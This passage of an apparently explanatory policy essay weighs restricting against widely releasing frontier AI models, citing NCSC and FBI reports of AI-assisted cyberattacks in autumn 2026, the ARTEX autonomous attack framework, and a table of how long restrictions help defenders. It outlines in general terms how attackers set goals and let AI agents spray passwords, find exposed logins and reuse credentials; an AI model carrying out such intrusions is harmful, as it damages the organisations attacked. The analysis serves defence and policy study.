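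Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining frameworks such as ARTEX with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, and the NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The two accounts may be compatible if the first was mainly about newly discovered software flaws and the second about old mistakes in how organisations set up their systems.

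AI agents can make known attacks more common. Suppose a method works against one target in 1,000. A person who tries it on 50 targets a year will break into one about every 20 years, while an agent that tries it on 5,000 will break into about five a year. In the expected-harm formula, Δp rises because each attacker can make many more attempts. The frameworks make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders detect them, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

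The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world. The FBI uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs it to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The attackers tried common passwords on many accounts, searched for exposed login pages and quickly reused any credentials they found. The FBI gave no number of incidents, but a separate US agency had responded to "numerous" attacks, which reports that week attributed to automated AI tools.

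People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security vendor Check Point, found that they may do little else. Check Point's researchers saw inside some attackers' control panels and report that an attacker can set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it.

### How much of this comes from flagship releases

Timing alone cannot connect the rise to a flagship. A rise that began in September could fit the release of ARTEX in July, of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, or of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September. But *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports an earlier FBI alert that dates attacks with ARTEX to at least August, so the September flagships cannot have started those campaigns.

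The NCSC's description also suggests that the attacks did not depend on the newest flagships. It mentions cheap open models, and typical attackers already had the techniques. Resold access is harder to classify, because a reseller could offer a current flagship or an older model. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published a breakdown of attacks by model.

The hacking case in Uren's account is much better evidence of a link, because investigators obtained a copy of the hacker's working files. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the leading public models when they came out, and both helped with real break-ins. So general access to flagships has contributed to some attacks, but little of the rise in autumn 2026 can be traced to any particular release. The spread of attack frameworks and cheap open models explains the rise better. The evidence is skewed towards careless attackers. For example, one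 of the FBI's signs of ARTEX is the word "artex" in the name a program sends when it contacts a website, which a more skilled attacker could change.

The strongest models may now be well ahead of what attackers are using. On 1 December the NCSC warned that recent models had taken "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had planted no flaw in it. The attacks reported in November used ordinary methods that needed nothing close to that ability, so they are weak evidence that wide access to the strongest models would be safe.

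### The case for wide access

Defenders also need capable models, and there are far more defenders than organisations in a programme such as Project Glasswing. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the UK government was using frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Much of the software everyone depends on comes from small volunteer projects. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software, but someone still has to choose which projects get help.

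Wide access also lets more people check a developer's claims, because independent scientists can't repeat experiments on a model they aren't allowed to use. The Amazon report on Fable 5, for example, led Anthropic to train a better classifier.

The argument from fairness is that restrictions tend to favour organisations that are already powerful. Large American companies were among the first to get Mythos Preview, and foreign partners had to wait longer when Mythos 5 returned in June. A hospital in a poorer country faces the same attackers but is less likely to have a contact at an AI company. Restriction also lets a few companies and officials decide who may use the best tools for attack and defence. A government could use such a model against its critics, and a company could use it to get ahead of its competitors.

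These arguments support different kinds of access. Defenders can benefit from code scans without being able to ask for working exploits. Outside scrutiny may need a few hundred independent researchers with full access and the right to publish, rather than 100 million users with limited access. Selective access does less to address the worry about concentrated power, because someone still has to choose the researchers.

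### The case for delay

Delaying wider access is most valuable when it lets defenders act first. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI may give defenders an advantage. If a browser company gets a model three months before attackers do, it can find and patch flaws before attackers discover them.

Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from getting the same model on the same day. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do. An attacker's agent can fail thousands of times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does serious harm. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not ready to be relied on. After defenders find a flaw, the software's maker also has to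 write a fix, and every user has to install it.

During a delay, however, attackers who have found a flaw by other means can keep exploiting it while most defenders wait for a better tool. People also go without the model's benefits in medicine, education and ordinary work, although a developer can reduce this loss by restricting only the dangerous functions, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

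### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction keeps an ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. If open-weight models match a flagship after six months, withholding the flagship for two years delays attackers by only about six months. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have recently lagged flagships by around four to seven months.

What defenders gain in that time depends on how fast they repair things. Suppose a model could find a fixed set of flaws, and defenders repair half of the remaining ones in each two-month period or, if they are slower, in each year:

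| Length of restriction | Flaws left if half go every two months | Flaws left if half go every year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 86% | 98% |
| 5 months | 18% | 75% |
| 7 months | 9% | 67% |

Fast defenders can remove most of the danger in five months, while slow ones remain nearly as exposed as before. A 13-day preview, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, achieves little for either group unless they use it for a few urgent repairs. It may still help a developer test its safeguards.

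Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. The prediction that open models would spread has held up well since June. But a lead of several months can still be useful to defenders, even if it always runs out. If a developer restricts the most dangerous functions of each new flagship, defenders get a new lead each time and can stay ahead for as long as open models trail the flagships.

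That lead could shrink, because nothing guarantees that the lag will stay at four to seven months. It also helps only the defenders who use it. A company that maintains a browser can fix it and send the update to nearly all users within weeks. But many victims of the autumn attacks had left old keys and unprotected interfaces in place, sometimes for years, and restricting access to a new flagship model would not have fixed either problem.
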